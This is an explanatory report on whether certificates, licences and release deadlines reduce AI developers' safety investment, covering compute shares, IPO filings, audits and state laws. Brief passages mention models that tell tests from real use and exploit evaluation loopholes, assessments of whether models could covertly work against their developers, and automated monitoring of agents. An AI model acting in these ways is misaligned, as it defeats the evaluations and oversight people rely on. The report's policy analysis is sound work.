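# Do certification and release deadlines reduce safety investment at AI developers?

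## What would it mean for a certificate or a release date to crowd out safety work?

Crowding out, a term from economics, would mean here that working towards a certificate or a release date causes a developer to do less of some safety work than it otherwise would have. AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their models for dangerous abilities, build filters against misuse, protect model files from theft and study how training shapes behaviour. They also work towards launch dates, and some also seek approval from outside bodies that check developers against a written standard. Preparing for an audit and meeting a launch date both take staff and time.

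### The four parts of safety investment

Safety investment consists of the staff, computing power, calendar time and decision-making authority that a developer gives to reducing harm from its models. Money buys staff and computing power, but time is harder to buy because a delayed model earns nothing until it launches. Authority here means the power to delay a release that colleagues want out, and it reduces revenue only when someone uses it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says the size of the risks depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

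One of these parts can grow while another shrinks. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks, while the tests use more and more computing power. Anyone tracking only computing power would think that testing had grown. A company could also triple its safety team without ever letting the team stop a launch.

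Anthropic increased several parts of its safety investment at once in November 2026. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, having already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. The company also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Two months earlier, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had argued that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that capabilities had to advance more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

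The effect of giving safety research more resources also depends on where they come from. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the extra computing power for safety is taken from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. If it is taken from capability research, they arrive later, and safety knowledge has longer to build up before each one. Gan treats safety research as a single activity, whereas crowding out happens within safety research, when one kind of safety work grows at the expense of another.

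### Certificates, licences, milestones and gates

A certificate is a statement by an outside body that a developer or a model meets a written standard. Certification is usually voluntary, so a developer can usually release a model without it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for a similar practice, in which outsiders check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards.

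A licence is official permission that a developer must have to train, release or sell a model. The legislation that Amodei proposed in November would work partly like a licence because, as Mathur describes it, regulators could block releases and even internal training if they judged the risk unacceptable.

A release milestone is a target date or event that a developer sets for itself, such as a product launch, a funding round or a stock market listing. Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 raised a record $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

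A release gate is a test or condition, set by law or by the developer, that a model must pass before release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, found that developers' frameworks set conditions for halting development and deployment if their safeguards fall short. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers voiced safety concerns, KTVU reports.

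A milestone has a fixed date, and the amount of work done by then can vary. A gate requires certain work, or at least a certain result, however long that takes. A certificate is a gate if a launch has to wait for it. If the company has promised customers that it will hold the certificate by June, the certificate becomes another milestone, and the staff preparing for it also have a deadline to meet.

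### Less work, different work or hurried work

Complaints about the pace of AI development often don't specify what has suffered. David Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI and helped draft its safety framework, wrote in The Atlantic that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks necessary. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports his criticism and OpenAI's response that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

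Robinson's sentence could mean at least three things. The first is that the company does less safety work in total than it otherwise would. The second is that the mix shifts from unmeasured to measured safety work. Measured work is whatever a certifier, regulator or buyer can see and reward, such as documents and standard tests. Unmeasured work is what outsiders cannot easily see or score, such as exploratory research or the search for unknown failures. Economic theory gives some reason to expect this shift when outsiders reward only what they can see. The third is that the company compresses the work into less time. OpenAI's answer concerns its authority to delay, and it could be true even if any of these three claims were also true.

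Suppose a developer does 100 staff-weeks of safety work on each release, with 60 spent on exploratory work and 40 on testing. A staff-week is one person's work for one week. The developer then decides to seek a certificate that needs 20 staff-weeks of preparation.

| Situation | Exploratory work | Testing | Certificate work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| New staff prepare the certificate | 60 | 40 | 20 | 120 |
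| Exploratory staff prepare it | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Exploratory staff prepare it, and a deadline removes 10 staff-weeks of testing | 40 | 30 | 20 | 90 |

If the developer hires new staff for the certificate, its other work carries on as before. If it uses the exploratory staff instead, a third of the exploratory work is lost, but the total stays at 100 staff-weeks and a headcount would show no change. Adding a deadline lowers the total to 90. In this example the deadline accounts for that whole drop, because with the deadline and no certificate the developer would have done 60 staff-weeks of exploratory work and 30 of testing, which also makes 90. The certificate changes only the mix of work.

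The table cannot show compression by itself, because staff-weeks do not measure how long the work took. Forty staff-weeks of testing might be ten people working for four weeks. If the launch date leaves only three weeks, the developer can accept 30 staff-weeks of testing, as in the last row, or assign 13 or 14 people and still complete about 40. With the second option, spending stays about the same while calendar time falls by a quarter.

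Whether a deadline harms safety work depends on whether the work can be divided among more people, and some of it can't. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models could help someone with dangerous biology. It reports that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Extra staff probably would not have shortened that trial by much.

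### Compared with what?

Each of these claims compares what happened with what would have happened without the certificate or the release date. Nobody observes the second case, and a before-and-after count can overstate or understate the effect.

Suppose the developer that hired new people and reached 120 staff-weeks had already planned to hire them for exploratory work. Without the certificate, it would have done 80 staff-weeks of exploratory work and 40 of testing, again 120 in all. The certificate has then displaced 20 staff-weeks of exploratory work, even though no figure in the developer's records went down. A recorded fall in safety work also doesn't show that the certificate caused it. If a developer's safety work falls from 100 to 90 staff-weeks in the year it seeks a certificate, it might have fallen to 70 without one, because money was short or a rival was about to launch.

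The timing of Anthropic's stock market listing does not show whether going public raises or lowers safety investment. The company listed its shares on 19 November, and eleven days later Amodei announced the delay and the transfer of staff. Other events could explain any rise in safety investment between October and December. Since the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, although Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic still faces pressure to manage Wall Street's expectations, so the delay might have been longer had the company stayed private. Developers also publish too little about their safety spending for outsiders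 to compare even the months before and after the listing with confidence.

### Spending on safety and being safe

The totals in the example (120, 100 and 90) measure effort, not whether the model is safer. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, a paper on workplace safety, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish "safety work", meaning activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, from "the safety of work", meaning the actual prevention of injury. They argue that because prevention is so hard to measure, organisations offer evidence of the activity instead of evidence of prevention.

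*Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (Provan and Rae, 2020), a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, traced the steps from safety work to a safer site. An induction course makes a site safer only if it changes what a worker knows, that knowledge changes how the worker acts, and the action changes the hazard, and each step can fail. A contractor may write a method statement simply because an inspector will ask for it. Provan had seen a 26-page one on spraying weeds with a non-toxic product. Inspectors cannot watch every site, so they end up regulating the paperwork. The claim about the mix of safety work has a close parallel in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019), which found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social tasks, and that physical safety work was organisationally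 difficult for them.

The same chain applies to the 20 staff-weeks of certificate work, which reduce harm only if preparing the documents exposes a weakness and somebody then repairs it. The exploratory work they displaced was not necessarily worth more. Sixty staff-weeks of looking for unknown failures may turn up nothing, and an outside standard may force a team to fix an obvious weakness that its researchers had neglected because it was dull.

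The same amount of testing, say 40 staff-weeks, can yield weaker evidence than it did a few years ago. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Models that calculate safety from effort have to include an assumed link between the two. In Gan's baseline simulation, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent with a more optimistic starting figure. These results depend on the model's premise that safety research builds knowledge that reduces later danger. They help in comparing ways to fund safety research, but they are not evidence that a given staff-week of it works.

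### The case that a certificate adds to safety work

The opposing hypothesis is that a certificate brings safety teams money, staff and authority they would otherwise lack. This is plausible because if customers ask for the certificate, the sales department will want it too, giving the safety team an ally with a budget. Rae and Provan, though sceptical, make the related point that an organisation could not pursue its core business if it could not convince outsiders that it was doing enough for safety. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to pay for the work of convincing outsiders, and they need not take the money from anything else.

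The most detailed testimony from inside an AI developer bears only indirectly on certificates, because it concerns a standard the company set for itself. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was meant to make staff treat certain safeguards as requirements for training and launching models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the latest revision, says he believes that without the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant as they are to jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) in the area of chemical and biological weapons.

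His explanation is mostly about authority. The policy created pressure for better filters, so researchers prioritized them. But the filters also had to go into production systems, run cheaply, work on partners' platforms and stay in place despite customers' complaints about wrongly blocked requests. That took help from people in many departments who had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. They cooperated because the company had a written goal and a senior officer responsible for it.

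This claim is more useful than a headcount because it addresses what would have happened otherwise. It is also the judgement of Karnofsky, who helped to invent such policies, though he does not present this one as a clean success. He is unsure whether resistance to these particular jailbreaks deserved so much effort. He worries that the policy's emphasis on protecting model files led the company to underinvest in the "unsexy" side of security, the many small repairs that guard against all sorts of attack. He also warns that such policies can divert safety-minded staff from what should be their top priorities. So the policy may have increased the total amount of safety work while also changing which kinds of work got done.

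In Karnofsky's account, the urgency also disappeared for the next levels of capability, because the safeguards they required looked so daunting. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that Anthropic also had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, since doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, and that the company gave this as a reason for the revision. An outside certifier could decide instead whether a threshold had been reached. But other departments would probably cooperate to the same degree only if a launch or a large contract had to wait for the certificate.

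## How much do AI developers spend on safety, and who can check?

Anthropic estimates that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. This is probably the most specific figure any leading developer has published, but it covers only one week and only computing power, not staff, time or authority. Financial documents from Anthropic and two smaller developers give more detail on computing costs, but analysts' breakdowns of those costs don't list safety separately.

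### Anthropic's 6 per cent

Anthropic published the estimate on 17 September 2026 in a post about the pace of its research. The 6 per cent is a share of research compute, the computing power a company uses to develop and study models rather than to serve customers. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives three examples of what counted as safety work: alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations. The sample week ran from 13 to 20 July, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Gan notes that the estimate relies on "best-effort" labels.

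Anthropic also reported that safety received about 12 per cent of the compute used for research driven by AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. If the company's total includes this research, agents cannot have used more than half of all research compute, because safety's overall share would then have exceeded 6 per cent. Safety's share of the remaining research must also have been below 6 per cent. For example, if agents used a quarter of all research compute, safety received about 4 per cent of the rest.

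Press accounts differ on what the category includes. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the 6 to 12 per cent as going to "safety monitoring", which is a different activity from those Infobae lists. The difference could be large because Anthropic monitors so many of its own agents. Mint reports that about 30,000 of them were at work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, and that an automated monitor screened every action before it took effect. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and passed about 50 to people. Such monitoring may use a lot of computing power and very little staff time, so counting it as safety work could raise safety's share of compute without changing the headcount.

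Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a large model. If a company had 100 researchers, 25 of them in safety, and each safety researcher used a fifth as much compute as each of the others, safety would have a quarter of the researchers but only about 6 per cent of the compute. So safety could account for a much larger share of Anthropic's staff than of its compute, though the published figure doesn't show that it does.

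The figure also excludes delays, which use no compute but may reduce sales. Gan reports that Anthropic says in the filing for its stock market listing that it has held back releases and limited the initial availability of some models so that safety measures could keep pace.

### What the stock market filing adds

Anthropic made its IPO filing public on 26 October 2026. Its computing and infrastructure costs were $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts the cost of serving paying customers at $2.38 billion, or at most 27 per cent of the $8.95 billion. Gan derives the same ceiling, and a ceiling of 38 per cent for all of 2025.

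The other 73 per cent covers free use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and the company's own use of its models, as well as research. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. Six per cent of that would be about $360 million over six months, or 4 per cent of everything Anthropic spent on computing. This rough calculation assumes that one week in July resembled the six months before it, that all internal use counted as research, and that an hour on a chip cost the same whatever the chip was doing.

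The price of the chips also understates what safety work costs the company, because chips running safety experiments can't serve paying customers at the same time. Anthropic says customers want more computing power than it has available. In the first half of 2026 it took in nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers. Additional customers might bring in less than that average, but serving them would still be very profitable. A certificate that requires a lot of model testing would increase demand for the same chips, whereas one that requires mostly documents would take up staff time.

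The filing does not separate spending on safety from spending on other research. In a passage quoted by Gan, Anthropic says it plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Tom's Hardware sorts the company's costs into serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Most safety work presumably falls under research and development, but the filters that screen customers' requests run whenever a model answers one, so the cost of running them probably counts as part of serving customers.

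Other developers' accounts have the same gap. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the industry, has broken down the 2025 spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai. The two Chinese companies had to publish detailed accounts when they listed in January 2026. Minimax spent $142 million of its $314 million in expenses over three quarters on research compute, and Z.ai spent $183 million of its $312 million over half a year. Epoch's other categories are inference (running models for users), staff and a remainder. Its Anthropic figures are less certain because they come from press reports of the company's projections.

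Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. If OpenAI had given safety 6 per cent of its research compute in both years, safety's share of all compute would have fallen from 4.5 to 3 per cent without any decision to reduce its share of research.

### The 20 per cent pledge and the call for a third

People discussing what developers should spend often cite two larger figures. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In 2024 Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan cites both, and his own model starts from an assumed 5 per cent of all computing power.

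| Figure | Share of what | For what |
|---|---|---|
| About 6% (Anthropic's estimate, 2026) | Research compute in one week | Safety work, including alignment, interpretability and evaluations |
| 20% (OpenAI's pledge, 2023) | All compute secured by then, over four years | Aligning superintelligence |
| At least a third (Bengio and co-authors, 2024) | Research and development budgets | Safety and ethical use |
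| 5% (Gan's assumption, 2026) | All compute | Safety research |

OpenAI's 20 per cent was a share of all its compute, including what it used for customers, so the closest equivalent for Anthropic is the rough 4 per cent above. However, the pledge applied only to compute OpenAI had secured by 2023. If a company's compute doubles every year, a fifth of the original amount is a twentieth of the total after two years. The phrase "over four years" could mean either a fifth of that capacity for the whole period or a fixed amount of computing spread across it. To judge whether OpenAI kept the pledge, an outsider would need to choose a reading and know how much compute the company had secured and how much its alignment researchers used.

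The call for a third is about budgets, which include salaries. Epoch's 2025 figures for Anthropic allow a rough comparison. The company spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else apart from inference. If safety received 6 per cent of that compute, it would also have needed about 72 per cent of the $2.9 billion to reach a third of the combined sum. Much of the $2.9 billion presumably paid for sales, administration and other things outside research, and excluding those would raise the required percentage. Anthropic was therefore almost certainly well short of a third, unless the July week badly understates its safety work.

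### Work that serves both purposes

A developer's reported figure could understate its safety spending, because much research makes a model both safer and more useful. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want, and also easier to sell. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, and called its figures conservative for that reason.

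A company's reported safety share can depend more on the counting rule than on what the company spends. Suppose that out of 100 units of research compute, 6 go to purely safety work, 10 to work that serves both safety and capability, and 84 to capability. Anthropic's rule gives a safety share of 6 per cent. Splitting the shared work evenly gives 11 per cent, and counting all of it as safety gives 16 per cent. A company could therefore nearly triple its reported share by changing the rule, without changing its research.

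Anthropic's rule is conservative for evenly balanced projects, but projects that lean slightly one way are harder to count accurately. Counting a project that is 60 per cent about safety entirely as safety would overstate the safety total, and leaving out one that is 40 per cent about safety would understate it. Whether these errors cancel out depends on the mix of projects.

Gan tests how much this matters in his model of a laboratory under regulation. The regulator has to fix the shares of compute before knowing how safety research works, and Gan tries 13 possibilities. In ten of them, safety work does not advance capability. With a limited allowance for lost customer services, the fixed shares in those cases leave the probability of catastrophe within 0.15 percentage points of what the regulator could have achieved with full knowledge. When safety work does advance capability, the gap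 can reach 5.9 points, assuming that customers can use all the compute that research eventually frees. Knowing in advance whether safety work advances capability would remove that worst-case gap, while knowing whether safety research is unproductive would leave it at 5.9. These results come from an assumed scenario, but they suggest that an auditor who checked only how many chips a safety team used would miss an important fact, namely whether the team's work also advanced capability.

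The labels would also miss much of the crowding out that a certificate might cause. Standard tests run for a certifier would probably count as safety work because they are evaluations. If they replaced exploratory interpretability research that used as much compute, the reported compute share would stay at 6 per cent. If five safety researchers stopped running experiments to write certification documents, the compute share would fall but the safety headcount would stay the same.

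### Publications, headcounts and ratings

Outsiders without access to a company's internal information sometimes count what it publishes. For *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. He had a Google language model classify each by its title as safety, capabilities or something else. He estimated that the safety share had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at DeepMind and clearly fallen at Anthropic.

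The fall at Anthropic surprised Finke, who suggested that the company's product teams may have started to publish more. A reader pointed out that the count had left out Anthropic's separate alignment site, where it puts many of its safety posts. If Anthropic moved more of its safety posts there over the years, the omission could explain some or all of the fall.

Another commenter objected that developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, which could badly distort the result. If a company with 90 capability projects and 10 safety projects published 5 of the capability projects and 8 of the safety projects, safety would make up 62 per cent of its published work. DeepMind, however, publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its main language models, which lowers its safety share. Finke also concedes that his method counts a short blog post and a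 major paper equally. His numbers describe what companies choose to publish, and I would not infer a change in spending from them.

As the staff-weeks example showed, headcounts can hide a change in the mix of work, so Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 employees is weak evidence of what they now do. Headcounts also become less informative as AI agents do more of the research. A safety team could run more experiments than before with fewer staff, or it could hire more people and have too little compute for them to use.

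Finke considers the AI Safety Index, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, a much better measure than his own count of papers. Unlike that count, ratings can cover policies, test results and governance, but they still depend largely on what raters can see. A developer that moved staff from exploratory research to policies and documentation might well receive a better grade, even though a study of crowding out would need to detect that shift.

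### Who can check

Outsiders can see Anthropic's total computing costs in a filing for which the company is accountable to securities regulators, but they have only the company's word for the share that goes to safety. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that outside knowledge about the automation of AI research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies; the same is true of outside knowledge about safety spending.

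The wording of a company's filing is also a weak guide to its safety spending. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic downplayed its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal business. If he is right, investors may have read a more modest account of safety spending in the filing than the public hears elsewhere.

Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews with researchers for a study of how quickly its models were improving. METR concluded that development was running about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the company's many redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. The study doesn't verify the 6 per cent figure because it covered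 the pace of progress, but similar access would probably be enough to do so. Anthropic also plans to host outside evaluators and give them access comparable to its employees', Ghaffary reports. These evaluators could ask a team why it had labelled a project as safety work.

Auditing a developer's safety spending from a distance would be harder. A cloud provider can tell whether a customer's chips are training a model or running one, Gan notes, but distinguishing safety research from capability research requires knowing what the researchers are trying to learn. The voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for independent auditors of their internal controls. It sets no amount of compute for safety research, so an auditor could approve a company's controls without checking how much compute goes to safety.

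### Is the share rising or falling?

A single week of data is not enough to answer this, even for Anthropic, because the timing of large training runs alone could change the figure a lot. Suppose safety teams used 6 units of compute every week, while the company's research used 100 units during a large run and 60 between runs. The safety share would move between 6 and 10 per cent.

When a company's total spending grows quickly, safety's share can fall while the amount spent on safety rises. According to Gan, Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to the second quarter of 2026. If safety's share of it had halved over that year, spending on safety compute would still have doubled. The share is more useful for judging whether safety is falling behind capabilities, and the amount for judging whether safety teams can run the experiments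 they need. Neither is enough to show whether safety spending was crowded out without an estimate of what the company would have spent otherwise.

Anthropic says it will publish these measurements regularly, which could eventually produce the first usable series. Suppose the share rises from 6 to 9 per cent in a year when the company also obtains a certificate. The extra compute might have gone to the certifier's tests, or to exploratory research unrelated to the certificate. The training runs might have been smaller that year, or staff might have labelled shared projects more generously. To distinguish these explanations, Anthropic would have to keep its labels constant, report the amount of compute as well as the share, and list work for outside assessors separately.

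## Which certificates and licences do AI developers seek, and what do these examine?

Most certificates that AI developers hold today cover how a company manages risk or protects data. A developer can get them without any outsider testing its models for dangerous abilities. Newer schemes in the United States bring outsiders closer to the models, but most are voluntary. No country appears to license frontier models, the most capable of their time, based on how dangerous they could be.

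### Management and security certificates

Business and government customers often ask AI developers for one or more of three approvals. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, SOC 2 is an American format for reports on how a company protects data, and FedRAMP is the US government's security programme for cloud services.

| Scheme | Who carries it out | What they examine | What the holder gains |
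|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A private certification body | Whether the company has a system for managing the risks of its AI, and follows it | A certificate to show customers |
| SOC 2 | An independent accountant | The company's controls over data, above all their security | A report that business customers often want before they share data |
| FedRAMP | An independent assessor, with authorisation from the US government | The security of a cloud service | Access to federal agencies as customers |

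Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification, and both Anthropic and OpenAI say they have SOC 2 reports. Federal agencies generally have to use cloud services with FedRAMP authorisation, so the authorisation works like a licence to sell to them. A developer can also sell to agencies through a cloud company that already has the authorisation, which leaves much of the security work to that company.

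An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor asks whether a company has a procedure for assessing the risks of its AI, who is responsible for it and whether records show that staff followed it. The auditor doesn't try to get the model to help design a pathogen, so a company could probably pass even if its procedure found very little.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares this with buying a car, where buyers want to know how the car performed in safety tests as well as how the factory was run. The paper argues for certificates based on real-world results, and warns that minimum standards can lead companies to do only what is required because they get no credit for doing more. It also cites a survey of 56 venture capital practitioners, 73 per cent of whom thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to be more successful financially. Only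 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Investors like these may value a certificate without knowing how little it covers.

Security, legal and compliance staff presumably do most of the preparation for these three approvals, so it may divert few resources from alignment research. It could even add to safety work, because SOC 2 and FedRAMP give developers a reason to make the routine security repairs that Karnofsky feared Anthropic had neglected. But this applies only to the systems that the audit covers, which may not include the computers on which researchers train models. Developers don't appear to publish how much money or staff time they spend on these approvals.

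### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that concerns safety more directly. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and political pressure but no penalty.

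In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations and said they would support its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model is rewarded for good results.
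- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish what it finds.

This comes much closer to examining a model's behaviour than an ISO audit does. Goodfire's part may also add to OpenAI's safety research, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The assessments will also take some staff time, since OpenAI says assessors may talk to the researchers and engineers responsible for the work, depending on what each assessment needs.

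Critics say OpenAI has kept that access too narrow. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

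These limits probably save OpenAI staff time. But Von Arx argues that employees help assessors find their blind spots, so an assessment that takes less staff time may also uncover fewer problems.

### Optional audits in California and Connecticut

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. AB 1405 creates a public register and, from 2029, bars unregistered auditors from doing the audits it covers. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organisations, which are private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, according to the article, partly because national and international standards were still developing.

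The laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Such an audit could check whether a developer follows the safety framework that California already requires it to publish. An earlier version of SB 813, summarised in an analysis for the California State Assembly, also counted an assessment against an "advanced safety standard" as a covered audit. Amendments on 24 August removed the state's plan to write such standards, according to a letter from the Business Software Alliance, which welcomed the change.

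The legal benefit of passing an audit also shrank. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's versions, shows that an early draft would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* interprets this as allowing courts to count an audit in the developer's favour, and advises investors to ask questions if a company has no audit record.

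An audit could also hurt a developer in court. The report must list the deficiencies the auditor found, how to correct them and whether the company followed its own safety standards, and the auditor must keep it for at least ten years. If the company failed to fix a serious fault described in the report, the report would help anyone suing it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues make the same point about voluntary disclosure: a risk that a company documented but didn't address can do it more damage than one it never acknowledged. Developers therefore have a reason to fix what an auditor finds, but also a reason not to commission the audit.

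To limit duplicate work, SB 813 requires the state to let companies reuse earlier audits with substantially similar requirements. According to Mondaq, these will probably include ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 audits, after a check for requirements they didn't cover. Reuse would reduce the staff time needed for a California audit. But if the state interprets "substantially similar" loosely, developers could fill much of a new safety audit with old evidence about data security.

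No developer can yet get an audit from a California verification organisation, because the state has not yet published the criteria for designating these organisations. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moved the deadline for the criteria from January 2028 to May 2027, and the deadline for the register from January 2029 to December 2027.

Connecticut has a similar scheme. A law enacted in spring 2026 lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five verification organisations in a multi-year pilot. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it from liability.

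### Compulsory audits and assessments

Illinois will require developers covered by its law to undergo audits from 2028, while California leaves the choice to developers. California may follow, as its Government Operations Agency recommended in November 2026 that the state set baseline safety standards and make outside checks compulsory. The checks would cover training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

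UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a proposal in which licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into tests, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. Officials could order a developer to halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the order would apply while a court reviewed it.

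Under a continuous check, safety staff would no longer have to drop other work to prepare for an annual audit, but some might spend all year answering the assessors' questions. The recommendations are not law. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that they go to a legislature that returns on 7 December, and that both the outgoing and incoming governors support them.

The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company can sell a high-risk AI system in the EU, such as software that ranks job applicants. The assessment covers areas including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.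 The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

Companies assess most of the listed uses themselves, including recruitment software, but some biometric systems and many regulated products need an outside body to assess them. The duty falls on whoever sells the high-risk system. If a software company builds a recruitment tool on Anthropic's Claude, the software company has to assess the tool. Anthropic may have to supply information about its model, but it doesn't need a certificate for it. The most demanding legal precondition for release among these schemes therefore mostly doesn't apply to frontier developers.

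### Does any country license frontier models?

China probably comes closest to requiring a licence for generative AI. Companies there generally have to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering generative AI to the public. The assessment largely concerns the content a model produces, including political content, rather than whether the model could help someone build a weapon. It applies to public services, so it isn't a licence to train a model or use one internally.

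In the United States, the main proposals would license the auditors. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations that report to federal overseers. California's November recommendations would also license verifiers. Neither proposal would require developers to get official permission before each release, though California's shutdown power would let officials intervene afterwards.

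*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a true licence, modelled on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. Any model that a developer plans to train with more than a set amount of computing power would go through these steps:

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, gives a timeline and estimates how its capabilities will develop. The regulator checks the agreed safety and security measures and authorises training.
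2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides draw up a list of requirements for release. The developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments, and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document that sets out how the developer may deploy it and what safety measures must continue.

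A developer would have a strong reason to pay for these experiments, because the model could not earn money until they were complete, but less reason to look for dangers that are not on the list. *Certified Safe* recognises part of this problem, naming among the main obstacles the difficulty of writing a comprehensive list of requirements and designing reliable experiments for each. It also warns that a developer might use an unapproved model internally, and that the computing threshold might cover safe models.

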